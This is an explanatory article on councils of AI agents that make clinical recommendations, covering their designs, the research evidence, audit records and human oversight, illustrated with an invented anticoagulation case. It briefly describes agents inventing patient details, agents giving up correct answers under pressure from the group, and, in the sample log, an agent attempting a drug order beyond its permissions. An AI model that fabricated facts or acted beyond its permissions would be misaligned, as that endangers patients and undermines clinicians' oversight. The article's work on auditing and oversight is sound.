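# Auditing and Human Oversight of Clinical Councils of AI Agents

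## What a clinical council is and what overseeing one means

A clinical council is a group of AI agents that work on one question about a patient and return a single recommendation. Each agent has a role, usually a medical specialty such as cardiology or a task such as checking drug doses. The agents answer the question and respond to one another's answers, and one of them writes up the result. Researchers also call this a "multi-agent system" or an "LLM council". The first wave of medical versions appeared in 2024, and most councils are still research systems.

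### From a language model to a council

Each agent is built on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a very large body of writing that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. It usually picks each fragment with some randomness, so the same medical question can get different answers on different tries. On its own, a model has only its training and whatever the user pastes in, so it cannot look up this morning's blood count.

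An agent is a language model with a role, instructions and sometimes tools, which acts over several steps. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* (Ahn, 2026) describes the usual mechanism. The model writes a short structured request, for example for the latest kidney results, but does not execute it. Software around the model, which Ahn calls the harness, runs the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then produces its next step. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. The harness also holds the permissions and keeps the logs, so a hospital that wants to know what an agent did has to look there. Ahn cites a test by Goodell and colleagues in which purpose-built clinical calculators cut the wrong answers of GPT-based agents on calculation tasks from 64% to 4.8%.

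The simplest way to get more than one opinion out of language models is to ask several copies the same question and take the most common answer. Members of a council also receive one another's reasoning and can change their answers, which copies in a simple vote cannot do. *Collaborative intelligence in AI* (Shaikh, Jeelani-Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) describes a small council of five copies of GPT-4, a model from 2023, that answered 325 questions from the US medical licensing exam. When the copies disagreed, a facilitator program summarised each copy's reasoning, wrote a question about the point of difference, and sent both back to all five with the exam question, repeating this until they agreed. On the questions where the copies disagreed at first, discussion corrected 53% of the wrong answers that a majority vote would have returned. It also changed some right answers to wrong ones.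 Corrections outnumbered these new errors by about five to one, but on so few questions that the true ratio could be anywhere between 1.1 and 22.8.

The practical difference is that a vote can do neither of these things. Whether the discussion is worthwhile is disputed. *A Review of Multi-Agent AI Systems for Biological and Clinical Data Analysis* warns that plain majority voting may account for most of the gains that researchers first credited to interaction between agents.

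### The meeting that councils imitate

Hospitals have long held meetings like this, especially in cancer care, where they are called tumour boards or multidisciplinary team meetings. A surgeon, an oncologist, a radiologist, a pathologist and a specialist nurse meet, often weekly, to discuss a list of patients. The treating doctor presents each patient, the radiologist shows the scans, the pathologist describes the biopsy, and the group debates the options. The chair then states a recommendation, and someone records it in the chart. The treating doctor discusses it with the patient and may depart from it.

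Some AI work leaves the human board in place. ESMO's *Artificial intelligence can assist multidisciplinary tumour boards make faster and data-informed decisions* describes two studies in which professionals with AI support made fewer errors and agreed more. Other work compares AI with the board's decisions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *LLM Agent Shows Concordance With Tumor Board Decisions in Hematologic Malignancies* (2026), for example, describes an agent for blood cancers. Concordance is useful to know about, but it can't show that the board was right.

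A council of AI agents imitates a meeting of clinicians but lacks some of what makes such a meeting work. The clinicians trained separately, and the radiologist, for example, has looked at the scan herself and answers for her opinion to an employer and a licensing body. The agents may all run on one model and differ only in their instructions. In *Agentic AI in medicine*, a review of 557 studies, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) name "superficial consensus" and correlated errors from a shared model as the main risks of the consultation format. In their view, a council's value depends on whether the roles match what the task needs and whether the exchange brings in new evidence or only repeats what the model would have produced anyway.

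### An invented case

One patient runs through the sections that follow. She is fictional, and so are her council and everything that happens to her.

A 78-year-old woman takes apixaban, a blood thinner, for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm in which clots can form in the heart and travel to the brain. She arrives at hospital with black stools and a falling blood count. Her doctors stop the apixaban, and an endoscopist finds a bleeding stomach ulcer and closes it with a clip. The next morning, the ward team asks the council whether and when to restart the drug. Restarting too early risks another bleed, waiting too long risks a stroke, and no test can show which day is best.

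The council has five agents:

- The cardiology agent estimates her risk of stroke while she is off the drug.
- The gastroenterology agent works from the endoscopy report and estimates the risk that the ulcer bleeds again.
- The pharmacy agent checks the dose, her kidney function and her other medicines.
- The verifier compares the draft recommendation with the chart before the council issues it.
- The chair combines the members' answers into the recommendation.

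Suppose the agents all agree that the patient should restart apixaban on day seven at her old dose. Suppose also that a nurse wrote in the admission note that she buys ibuprofen for her knees, but the hospital's medication list, which every agent worked from, omits it. Ibuprofen can cause ulcers, and taking it with apixaban makes bleeding more likely.

People in the field already have this task in mind. Dinc and Ardic's *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* gives the example of an agent told to "optimize anticoagulation for this patient". The agent would retrieve guidelines, assess bleeding risk, check interactions and recommend a monitoring schedule.

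### Three questions about one recommendation

Overseeing a clinical council involves asking whether the record of its work is trustworthy, whether its discussion really checked the evidence, and whether a clinician can stop a wrong decision in time. These questions need separate answers because a hospital can do well on one and badly on the others.

The audit record stores what each agent received, produced and did, with times and software versions. Ahn lists what a clinical system with several agents has to preserve: the identity of each role, the identity of the patient, the source of each input, the log of actions, and the routes by which a case reaches a human. For the bleeding patient, a good record would show that all the agents used the medication list and none opened the nurse's note. Reasons are harder to record than actions because an agent's explanation is itself generated text.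 The cardiology agent's explanation of its estimate may not be faithful, meaning that it may not describe what actually produced the number.

Reviewers disagree about whether using several agents makes decisions easier to follow. Salehi, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI and Large Language Models in Radiology*, see a possible advantage in agents that exchange messages in ordinary language, because a person can read reasoning that would otherwise stay inside one model. Yi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, worry about "compound opacity", where layers of interaction make a decision harder to trace. Both points seem right, since a person can read the messages but they may not reflect how the agents reached their decision. Fan and colleagues advise evaluators to focus on what they can observe, such as tool outputs and retrieved sources.

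A complete and honest record can still document a poor discussion. The bleeding council was unanimous, but its members relied on the same incomplete list, so their agreement counts as only one check on the question of other medicines. Agreement that does not come from independent checking of the evidence is called false consensus. Discussion can produce it even when one member starts out right. In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026), three agents with assigned roles answered medical questions alone, consulted one another and then gave final answers. When the dissenting agent held the only correct answer, it switched to the majority's wrong one in 59–72% of cases. A doctor who receives a unanimous recommendation therefore needs to know how the members came to agree.

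Oversight also depends on timing. An auditor might spot the missing ibuprofen within five minutes of opening the file, but that is too late to stop the patient taking her first tablet if she took it on Wednesday and the auditor opens the file on Thursday. *AI agents in clinical practice* (Xu, Ko and Kvedar, 2026) warns that errors can spread through linked steps before any person intervenes. It gives the example of a transcription error, which leaves a flawed note in an older system but can trigger automated medication orders in an agent workflow. The clinician also has to notice that something is wrong, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is mistaken, makes that harder, particularly on a busy ward.

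### Audit and oversight

In an audit, someone who took no part in a decision examines how it was made, against a standard that existed beforehand. Oversight is broader and includes all the arrangements through which people with authority over a system decide what it may do, watch it, stop it and correct it. Without oversight, nobody is in a position to act on an audit's findings. Ardic (2026), in *Clinical AI agents*, points out that human oversight is a deployment safeguard, not a built-in capability of an agent, so a hospital that buys a council still has to set up the oversight.

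People can step in before, during or after a council's action. Under approval before action, a clinician must agree first, so the pharmacy gets no order for apixaban until the attending physician signs it. Under supervision with power to intervene, the system acts while a person watches and can halt it. For instance, the council might order repeat blood counts by itself, while the ward doctor sees each order and can cancel it. In review afterwards, people examine finished decisions. A committee could, for example, check a sample of council cases every month. This is too late to help the patients in the sample, but it can reveal recurring errors, such as a medication list that keeps missing drugs bought at the supermarket.

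The choice among these depends mostly on how much harm an action can do and whether anyone can undo it. An unnecessary blood count does little harm, but a dose of apixaban keeps acting for about a day. Dinc and Ardic make roughly this distinction. In their approach, agents gather information and prepare, and a clinician explicitly approves any high-impact action. They also want checks on each encounter (missing data, inconsistencies), on daily operation (how often clinicians override the system) and on the whole deployment (falling performance, differences between patient groups). Fan and colleagues treat autonomy as a property of a particular task, setting and set of permissions, rather than of the model. On that view, the same council could be allowed to order blood counts on its own but not to prescribe on its own.

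Xu and colleagues doubt that a human sign-off is enough. Agents are designed to act on their own, and physicians short of time tend to defer to them, so a physician may sign off after very little review. Xu and colleagues want oversight to cover the authority the hospital has delegated to the system as well as the accuracy of its output.

### Where the field stands in late 2026

Research on medical AI agents is large and growing, but little of it comes from routine care. Fan and colleagues gathered studies up to July 2026 on every kind of medical agent, including councils. Most of the studies rely on public benchmarks, simulations, old patient records or small expert panels. Few are prospective, meaning that they follow a system forward in time in a working hospital.

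Yi and colleagues bring together several earlier reviews. Gorenshtein and colleagues found 20 peer-reviewed studies of agents in clinical medicine. None was a prospective multicentre trial, and 65% used synthetic or curated data. Collaco and colleagues found seven eligible studies, one of which involved deployment with real patients. Ode and colleagues reviewed 32 multi-agent studies, more than 60% of which were proofs of concept. *Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research* adds that studies rarely addressed clinical outcomes or safety. These reviews draw on overlapping literature, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of reviews suggests. Still, Ardic reached much the same conclusion in November 2026.

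Commercial products look no better. Xu and colleagues searched for agents up to October 2025 and graded 29 on a four-tier scale. Twenty had no peer-reviewed evaluation. The other nine reached only the next tier, early observation or simulation, and none had a prospective study of its effect on care or a randomised trial.

The agents that hospitals already run tend to have narrower roles than a council, closer to administration. Hughes (2026) reports in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* that the institute is extending a voice agent to all eight of its North Carolina sites, after a pilot in which the share of calls going directly to triage nurses fell by nearly two-thirds. *Agentic AI in Dermatology* describes agents at Ochsner Health that continuously review primary care providers' patient panels, and a plan at Duke Health for agents that handle scheduling and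 care coordination in cardiology. Councils are at an earlier stage; *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) reports that they can improve diagnosis and safety on eye cases, and calls for prospective tests with physicians in the loop.

Many of the accuracy figures in this literature come from outdated models, so today's councils would probably score higher on the same questions. But the hospital studies would still be missing.

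Several public bodies influence whether a council like the invented one could reach patients. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Xu and colleagues report that it had approved over 1,000 AI-enabled devices by January 2025. In the European Union, national governments designate organisations called notified bodies, which assess all but the lowest-risk medical devices before they go on sale. Authorities in each member state enforce the rules for devices already on the market. The European Commission and national authorities both enforce the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The World Health Organization issues guidance and has called for urgent attention to how countries govern AI in health, but it cannot approve or ban products.

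## How a council proposes, discusses and verifies a decision

Two research systems established the basic design of medical councils. MedAgents, released in late 2023, assigned fixed specialties to copies of one language model and had them debate exam questions and pool their opinions. MDAgents, released in April 2024, first judged how difficult a question was, then chose between a single agent and a team. Later designs drop or reorder some steps, but the full process has six: intake and routing, choice of specialists, independent first answers, exchange of criticism, a vote or a chair's synthesis, and verification.

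### From the chart to the discussion

Intake turns the patient's chart and the clinician's question into a case summary that the agents can read. A mistake here affects every later step. For the bleeding patient, the summary omits the nurse's note about ibuprofen.

Research teams handle intake more carefully than a busy ward could easily manage. Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*, had a language model separate the observations in each clinic note from the prescriptions, then checked every patient's record by hand against the original. Intake can also add data that nobody observed. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multidisciplinary Team–Based Large Language Model Framework for Predicting Postoperative Neurological Complications*, built a council that estimates the risk of stroke, coma and similar complications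 after emergency surgery on the aorta. When an older record lacked a measurement, their software filled in a statistical estimate without labelling it as an estimate in the text the agents read.

Routing determines how many of the council's agents work on a case. Sending a hard case to a single agent skips the discussion it needs, while sending an easy one to the full team wastes money. Using the largest team for every case may also be less safe. *When Teamwork Fails* reports that, in tests on predicting deaths in intensive care, more complex arrangements of agents became disproportionately sensitive to small changes in their input.

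Some councils always have the same members. In others, an agent reads the case summary, picks the roles and tells each specialist what to look for. Li and colleagues, whose surgeon, anaesthetist and neurologist agents all ran on one model, caution that such roles are mainly "distinct perspectives rather than truly independent information sources". The choice of roles fails when none of them covers the problem. On the bleeding patient's council, for example, no agent is assigned to find out what she takes at home.

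Each specialist now receives the case and answers it without seeing the others' work. Ideally, each one returns a definite answer with reasons, in a fixed format that software can compare. The specialists have to answer before any discussion, because an agent that has read a colleague's answer no longer offers an independent opinion. Answers given separately can still share a mistake, as they did over the medication list.

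In the exchange of criticism, agents respond to the first answers with critiques, rankings or revised answers. In the aortic surgery council, a supervisor agent asks each of the three specialists for a probability and a reason, and continues the discussion until the three probabilities lie within 0.1 of one another or 17 rounds have passed. It then averages them. Estimates of 12%, 16% and 21% would count as agreement. The specialists nearly always agreed; in one test set, the best version of the council failed to reach agreement on only 2 of 230 patients. Criticism is useful when one agent points to evidence that the others missed, but it can also persuade an agent to abandon a correct answer.

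### Combining the answers and checking the result

The simplest way to combine agents' answers is to take the majority. Suppose three agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, so one agent's mistake doesn't change the probability of another's. All three are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384, since any of the three can be the one that errs. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time, so voting reduces the error rate from 20% to 10.4%.

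That gain depends on the agents making their errors independently. If the three agents always make the same errors, the vote matches what any one of them would have answered alone, and accuracy stays at 80%. If they give the same answer on half the questions and err independently on the other half, the majority is right 84.8% of the time. The agents also have to be right more than half the time. Three independent agents that are each right 40% of the time reach a correct majority only 35.2% of the time, so voting lowers accuracy on questions that most agents get wrong.

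Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. In an earlier test, GPT-4 scored about 88% on the exam questions that Shaikh and colleagues gave to their council of five GPT-4 copies. Five independent agents with that accuracy would all miss the same question about once in 40,000. The five copies all missed 10 of 325, presumably because questions that are hard for one copy are hard for the others. On seven of those ten, they chose the same wrong answer, so the facilitator found no disagreement and no discussion took place. The council never reached a right answer when no member had started with one. Discussion still helped overall, with 94.7% of final answers correct, compared with 91.7% for a majority vote on the first answers, a difference of ten questions.

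A chair reads the answers and any critiques, weighs the reasons and writes a draft recommendation, so it can side with a minority that has better evidence instead of just counting votes. But it can also drop a sound point because only one member made it, and any mistake it makes goes straight into the draft.

The verifier checks the draft against the chart and either approves it or returns a list of objections. The usefulness of this check depends on which parts of the chart the verifier reads. If it reads only the medication list that the other agents used, the draft will match even if that list is missing a drug. A search of the whole chart for drug names would find the nurse's line about ibuprofen.

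Liu, Carrero and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, measured how well a simple filter caught facts invented by their diagnosing agents, which often made up details such as a patient's reply to a question or the result of a test that no one had requested. The most accurate version did this 461 times in 214 simulated consultations. The filter, which ran on the same language model, stopped 367 of these inventions, but the rest got through in 77 consultations, more than a third of the total. The final diagnoses in those consultations were not significantly less accurate than in the others, possibly because a false lead prompted the agent to gather more information, but it would be unwise to rely on that with patients.

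### Eye cases: answer, rank, synthesise

The councils in *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* have no specialist roles. Each has four models from different developers, so any differences of opinion come from how the developers trained them.

First, each of the four models receives the same written case and returns its most likely diagnosis, four alternatives and five next steps. Software then removes the models' names, labels the answers A to D and sends all four to every model. Each model describes the strengths and weaknesses of every answer, including its own, and ranks them from best to worst. Finally the chair, the model that ranked highest on a public leaderboard, receives the case, the four answers and the four reviews, and writes the council's answer, which no separate verifier checks. No model revises its own answer after seeing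 the others, so none can switch to the majority's view, but the chair can still overlook a good answer.

The researchers ran three such councils in early 2026 on 100 invented eye cases. One council used flagship commercial models (Gemini 3 Pro, Grok-4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro), one used faster and cheaper commercial models, and one used open models that anyone can download. All 12 models also answered the cases alone.

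| Council | Correct diagnosis, members' average | Correct diagnosis, council | Potentially harmful answers, members' average | Potentially harmful answers, council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 90.8% | 95.0% | 22.5% | 10.0% |
| Fast | 86.5% | 96.0% | 31.8% | 16.0% |
| Open | 83.2% | 91.0% | 38.5% | 22.0% |

These are large improvements, and human clinicians had scored 83.7% on the same cases in an earlier study. But the comparison is with the average member, and a hospital choosing a single model would choose the best one available. GPT-5.2 alone gave potentially harmful answers seven percentage points less often than the fast council it belonged to. Both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro also produced more complete lists of possible diagnoses and more complete treatment plans than their own councils. Weaker members seem to have made the councils' answers worse than the strongest member's own.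 The study also didn't test a plain vote among the four models, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the reviews and the chair rather than from asking four models.

An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, graded all the answers against ophthalmologists' notes. A second AI judge's grades matched closely on diagnoses but only moderately on harm. The second judge found harm in 33.2% of the flagship members' answers, compared with 22.5% for the first. Both judges rated the councils safer than their average member, so that finding is more reliable than the exact harm rates.

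Councils reduced harmful advice more than harmful omissions. Omission alone made about 10% of all council answers harmful, compared with 14% of all single-model answers. But it accounted for a larger share of the councils' harmful answers, 60.4% against 44.5% for single models. Omissions may have fallen less because a chair keeps what several members agree on and discards what only one mentions. If just one agent on the bleeding patient's council had read the nurse's note and brought up ibuprofen, a chair working that way might have left it out.

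### CAMP: a new panel for each patient

*One Panel Does Not Fit All* (Lu, Lin and Zhang, 2026) presents CAMP, the Case-Adaptive Multi-agent Panel, which is built around an agent that plays the attending physician. This agent reads the patient's notes and a list of candidate diagnoses, and provisionally accepts or rejects each one. It then recruits three specialist agents and tells each in one sentence what to examine. One patient had an unsteady gait, had been drinking vodka, and had a scan that did not show one of the arteries supplying his brain. For his case, the attending agent recruited a neurologist, a vascular surgeon and an addiction specialist.

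The specialists work separately. Each one votes keep, refuse or neutral on every diagnosis, and gives a quotation from the notes, a confidence score and a reason. Neutral is for diagnoses the specialist can't judge. For example, an addiction specialist has nothing useful to say about a narrowed artery in the neck, so a forced yes or no would only add noise.

Software then counts the votes on each diagnosis and picks one of three routes:

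- If nobody opposes the specialists who expressed an opinion, and they outnumber the neutrals, their verdict stands. On a panel of three, that takes two or three keeps with no refusal, or two or three refusals with no keep.
- If two or three specialists are neutral, the attending agent's provisional decision stands, because the panel evidently lacks the expertise.
- If at least one specialist votes keep and at least one votes refuse, the attending agent arbitrates. It rereads the notes together with every specialist's quotation, confidence and reason, and then decides.

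Arbitration can keep a diagnosis that a majority vote would reject. In one case, two specialists rejected mastitis, an inflammation of the breast, because the patient had no signs of illness in the rest of her body and her scan showed no abscess. The infectious disease agent voted to keep the diagnosis because the breast was red and swollen. The attending agent accepted it, reasoning that the missing signs appear at a later stage, and the hospital had also diagnosed mastitis. The proposal to restart apixaban on day seven would not have reached arbitration. Specialists don't disagree over a fact that all of them lack, so three keep votes would have sent the proposal down the first route.

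The main test used the records of 2,000 patients from a Boston hospital, with the final diagnoses hidden. For each patient, the system had to pick the one to three correct diagnoses from a list of 6 to 12. This is easier than real practice, where doctors aren't given such a list. Lu and colleagues also included only patients with three or fewer final diagnoses, which would exclude many 78-year-olds.

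With Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024, CAMP picked exactly the right set of diagnoses for 67.1% of patients, against 44.3% for a single agent. But a plain majority vote among agents with identical instructions reached 66.6%. The chosen specialists, neutral votes and arbitration together therefore produced exactly the right set for 11 more patients in 2,000. The gain was larger on the F1 score, which runs to 100 and penalises both missed and wrongly accepted diagnoses. CAMP scored 87.5 and the majority vote 85.8. With the much stronger GPT-5.4, CAMP raised the share of patients with exactly the right set only from 74.65% to 75.65%.

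It isn't clear that choosing a panel for each patient beats using a fixed one. With a third model, Gemma-3-27B, CAMP's F1 score was slightly lower than those of a panel modelled on MedAgents and a design in which a devil's advocate attacks every proposed diagnosis. CAMP's choices of specialist were sensible. Psychiatric patients usually got a psychiatrist, and podiatry patients, whose foot problems can come from diabetes, often got an endocrinologist. In a smaller test on 200 patients, accuracy rose as the panel grew from one specialist to three, then levelled off.

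### CONSILIUM: specialists built from known mistakes

Rajesh and colleagues developed their epilepsy council after examining the errors of a single agent. They wanted a system that could suggest drugs for children with epilepsy in Uganda, where specialists are scarce. Two neurologists reviewed the agent's work on 60 clinic visits and found that it repeatedly treated discontinued drugs as current, used outdated weights, recommended medicines that the clinic could rarely get, and overlooked infection as a cause of new seizures.

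CONSILIUM has an agent to address most of these faults. A diagnostician classifies the seizures, a treatment analyst reconstructs the drug history, a paediatrician considers age and weight, a formulary agent considers which drugs are available, and a tropical medicine agent looks for infections. They read the same notes and write separate reports. An epileptologist agent chairs the council and combines the reports into three ranked drug regimens. A pharmacologist agent, the only dedicated verifier in the three designs, then checks doses, safety and interactions, and sends any objections back to the chair before the council issues the regimens.

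The researchers also gave a single agent one long prompt containing all the specialists' instructions. If the council does better than this agent, the difference can't be due to the medical content of the instructions. The table gives the share of visits at which one of a system's three regimens exactly matched the drugs the treating physician chose, in two groups of patients from different hospitals.

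| System | Group A, visit 1 | Group A, visit 2 | Group A, visit 3 | Group B, visit 1 | Group B, visit 2 | Group B, visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 66.0% | 74.4% | 75.6% | 65.9% | 70.1% | 71.8% |
| One agent with all the instructions | 74.7% | 81.9% | 83.4% | 64.3% | 77.7% | 79.0% |
| CONSILIUM | 79.5% | 88.0% | 91.0% | 71.5% | 83.0% | 86.8% |

The council led the combined agent by five to eight points in all six columns. In five of them, though, roughly half of its lead over the original single agent came from the better instructions alone. CONSILIUM also calls a model at least seven times per visit, while the combined agent calls it once, so some of the remaining lead may come from the extra computation rather than the division into specialists.

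Individual specialists' contributions varied. Removing the paediatrician lowered accuracy at the first visit from 71.5% to 61.0% in group B but raised it by one percentage point in group A. A hospital that copied this council would need to find out which members help with its own patients.

Matching the physician's choice is an imperfect test of a system. Physicians usually continued the same drugs at later visits (85% of cases in group A and 77% in group B), so a system can score well at those visits by changing nothing. A suggestion that differs from the physician's choice can also be medically sound. The neurologists found the single agent's suggestions acceptable in 104 of 120 judgements, even though the researchers had deliberately filled the sample with mismatches.

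The study's findings on deferral, in which a system hands a case to a clinician, come from a different system, MANANA. It writes its own instructions by comparing its suggestions with real prescriptions for 50 patients, revises the instructions over 15 rounds and keeps the earlier versions. For a new case, it runs the five best versions, gives more weight to those that did well on other patients, and measures its confidence by how strongly they support the same regimen. In group B, the top suggestion matched the physician's choice in 75% of all cases, in 95% of the half where confidence was higher and in 99% of the quarter where it was highest. In group A, the figures were 70%, 90% and 96%.

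CONSILIUM produces no such score, and using several agents doesn't by itself reveal which cases are doubtful. MANANA's high-confidence suggestions are probably what the local physician would prescribe, but the score doesn't show that they are the best treatment. Rajesh and colleagues chose the cut-offs after the fact, so a clinic would have to set its own in advance and check that they work.

In a later comparison, a neurologist found both systems' reasoning sound but often preferred MANANA's suggestions because all three followed one plan. CONSILIUM sometimes offered three plausible regimens that followed different plans, which leaves a busy clinician with more to decide.

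### Against one strong model

Councils help most when their members are moderately capable models. In the eye study, the fast and open models gained about twice as much accuracy as the flagship ones. CAMP added almost nine points to Llama-3.1-70B's F1 score but little more than one to GPT-5.4's. Some models are too weak to divide the work well. With the small model Ministral-3-14B, MANANA's single-agent version reached 59.3% first-visit accuracy in group A, while its version with specialists reached only 41.1%. Models have improved since these experiments, so a council of today's best models probably has even less room to improve accuracy on questions like these.

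The aortic surgery study comes closest to a test on current hospital patients. It included 763 past patients and 120 whom the researchers enrolled as they came in. It measured how well each system ranked patients by risk, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the past patients held back for testing, GPT-5 scored 0.813 as a single agent and 0.842 as a council, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result was similar on the newly enrolled patients. With another model, DeepSeek-V3, the council did slightly worse on those new patients than the single agent.

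Better information improved the score more than discussion did. When Li and colleagues gave the single GPT-5 agent summary statistics from earlier patients, its score rose from 0.703 to 0.813. A random forest, a conventional statistical method that uses no language model, scored 0.786. When the researchers cut the data to the 15 most useful measurements, the random forest scored slightly higher than the council, 0.831 to 0.812. A hospital may therefore not need agents for a narrow prediction from structured numerical data.

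Open-ended decisions may suit councils better. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Multi-Agent LLMs in Multidisciplinary Team Decision-Making for Challenging Cancer Cases*, used data from real cancer team meetings, where several treatments can be reasonable. Agents with specialist roles that talked to one another came closer to the human team's decisions than the other approaches, including single agents. The study again measured only concordance, but its task resembles a council's intended work much more than an exam does.

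All this takes computation, which researchers count in tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. CAMP used about 15,500 tokens per patient, compared with 1,900 for a single agent and 6,300 for the majority vote that performed nearly as well. Each eye case took nine model calls instead of one.

Liu and colleagues measured the tokens and time used by general-purpose agents with web search and other tools, not by a council of specialists. In simulated consultations, the best version of the agents diagnosed 60.3% of cases correctly, compared with 51.4% for the underlying model alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The agents used almost 12 times as many tokens and took 69 seconds per case instead of 32. On 862 hard exam questions, they scored 30.3%, significantly higher than the underlying model's 23.2%, but used about 100 times as many tokens. GPT-4.1, a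 stronger model, scored 28.8% working alone.

An extra minute hardly matters when the question is which day to restart apixaban. It would matter more in an emergency, or if the council ran on every patient in the hospital. The hospital might also benefit more from spending the money on a better single model or a more complete medication list. To find out whether the discussion itself is worth the extra time and money, a hospital would have to compare the council with its best single model, with that same model given all the specialists' instructions, and with a simple vote that uses the same amount of computation as the council. CAMP's tests include a vote that uses less computation, but no agent with the combined instructions. The epilepsy study tests the combined instructions but doesn't compare CONSILIUM with a vote, and the eye study makes neither comparison.

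## The audit record and whether it shows the real reasons

A week after the recommendation, the bleeding patient's doctor might want to know why the council chose day seven. Asking the agents again would only produce new text, written after the event, so the doctor has to rely on the audit record. The record can establish what each agent received and did if the hospital stored the right information and nobody has altered it. Establishing why an agent gave its answer is harder.

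### What each entry needs

The record needs one entry for each event, such as an agent receiving the case summary, calling a tool or casting a vote. The design in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) records inputs, the policy conditions in force, the resulting actions, and every human approval, override and correction. Many existing tools record less. According to *ClinGuard* (2026), a governance framework for clinical agents, safety filters for language models typically log each request without clinical provenance, and evidence-search products log only what they retrieve.

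A council's record needs the following:

- Time: when the event happened, by one clock that all the software shares.
- Agent identity: which agent acted, in which role and for which patient.
- Model and prompt version: the exact model release, its settings and the full text of the agent's instructions.
- Case inputs: the text the agent received and the version of the chart it came from.
- Retrieved sources: the passage itself and the edition of the guideline, as well as the title.
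- Messages: the sender, the recipient and the full text.
- Tool calls: the request and the result.
- Votes: each agent's vote before and after discussion, including abstentions.
- Refused actions: what the agent tried to do and which rule stopped it.
- Clinician's response: whether the clinician accepted, changed, rejected or ignored the recommendation, and any reason given.

Every entry should include the time, identity and version, and its other contents depend on the event. The record should also include the votes taken before the discussion, which are easy to forget. Without them, an auditor can't tell whether the council agreed from the start or persuaded a dissenter.

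Here is a shortened record for the bleeding patient, as invented as she is.

| Entry | Time | Who | Event | Version or source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02:10 | Intake software | Builds the case summary from the endoscopy report, blood results and medication list. Leaves out 14 documents, including the nurse's admission note. | Chart as of 09:02 |
| 2 | 09:02:31 | Cardiology agent | Retrieves a guideline passage on restarting blood thinners. Votes for day 7. | Model release 4, cardiology prompt 12 |
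| 3 | 09:02:36 | Gastroenterology agent | Reads the endoscopy findings. Votes for day 7. | Model release 4, gastroenterology prompt 9 |
| 4 | 09:02:38 | Pharmacy agent | Sends her age, weight and kidney function to the dose calculator, which returns her old dose. Votes for day 7. | Model release 4, pharmacy prompt 15 |
| 5 | 09:02:40 | Pharmacy agent | Tries to place a provisional order. The software refuses, because this role may not order drugs. | Permission rule 3 |
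| 6 | 09:03:15 | Chair | Counts three votes for day 7 and none against. Writes the draft. | Model release 4, chair prompt 7 |
| 7 | 09:03:29 | Verifier | Compares the draft with the medication list. Raises no objection. | Model release 4, verifier prompt 11 |
| 8 | 09:03:31 | Chair | Issues the recommendation. | Draft from entry 6 |
| 9 | 11:47:05 | Attending physician | Opens the recommendation, accepts it after 40 seconds and places no order yet. | Hospital login |

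An auditor could find the fault from two of these lines. Entry 1 lists the admission note among the documents that intake left out, and entry 7 shows that the verifier used the same medication list as the other agents. Many logs would store only what the software used, so the auditor would see three consistent answers and a check that found no problems, with no sign that another document existed. A record should therefore also list the documents in the chart that the software did not read.

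Other entries need more careful reading. The refused order in entry 5 did no harm, but if the pharmacy agent tried the same thing on every patient, that would show that its instructions don't match its permissions. The 40 seconds in entry 9 may mean that the physician was careless, or that she knew the case well.

### Who took each action

Attribution takes more than a name in a column. All five agents may run on one model, so "the model did it" narrows nothing down, and an auditor who blames the wrong agent will go on to correct the wrong prompt. Alzahrani and Alaskar (2026), in *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?*, found that the log of a pipeline could name the wrong agent even though the pipeline kept its agents apart in separate containers. A hospital can turn the safeguards they recommend into requirements for a vendor:

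- The software that carries the messages issues each agent its own credential and takes the agent's identity from it.
- Each agent can open only the messages addressed to it.
- The council's agents can't read the log.
- The log includes refused actions, under the identity of the agent that attempted them.
- The vendor has tested the system with a misbehaving agent as well as with agents that work as intended.

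These safeguards add little delay. In a small test with two scripted agents and no language model, Alzahrani and Alaskar's version added about a quarter of a millisecond to each message. Even a much longer delay would hardly matter in a council whose members take many seconds to answer.

*ClinGuard* also allows only a policy layer to write to the log, and keeps that layer separate from the agent that drafts and proposes and the agent that checks the evidence. Preventing agents from reading the log also stops them from seeing one another's first answers before giving their own. An auditor agent needs to read the log but takes no part in the decision, so the hospital can give it a separate, read-only credential.

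### Where each statement came from

Provenance should link each statement to the exact passage behind it. A citation to "Section 4 of the guideline" stops being useful when the next edition renumbers its sections. Even a precise link can lead to a passage that does not fully support the statement. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) points to automated audits in which medical models often cited papers that were only loosely relevant or did not fully support the claim. An auditor can catch this by reading the passage.

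Reading the passage won't show whether it influenced the answer. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, distinguishes a source that supports a statement from one that helped to cause it. Suppose the cardiology agent saw the gastroenterology agent vote for day seven, copied that answer and then found a guideline that fits it. The guideline supports the answer but had no part in producing it. If the gastroenterology agent later turns out to have misread the endoscopy report, an auditor who relies on the citation won't realise that the cardiology answer is in doubt too. The order of the entries would show that the cardiology agent found the guideline after seeing the vote, which is one reason to store messages and retrievals with exact times.

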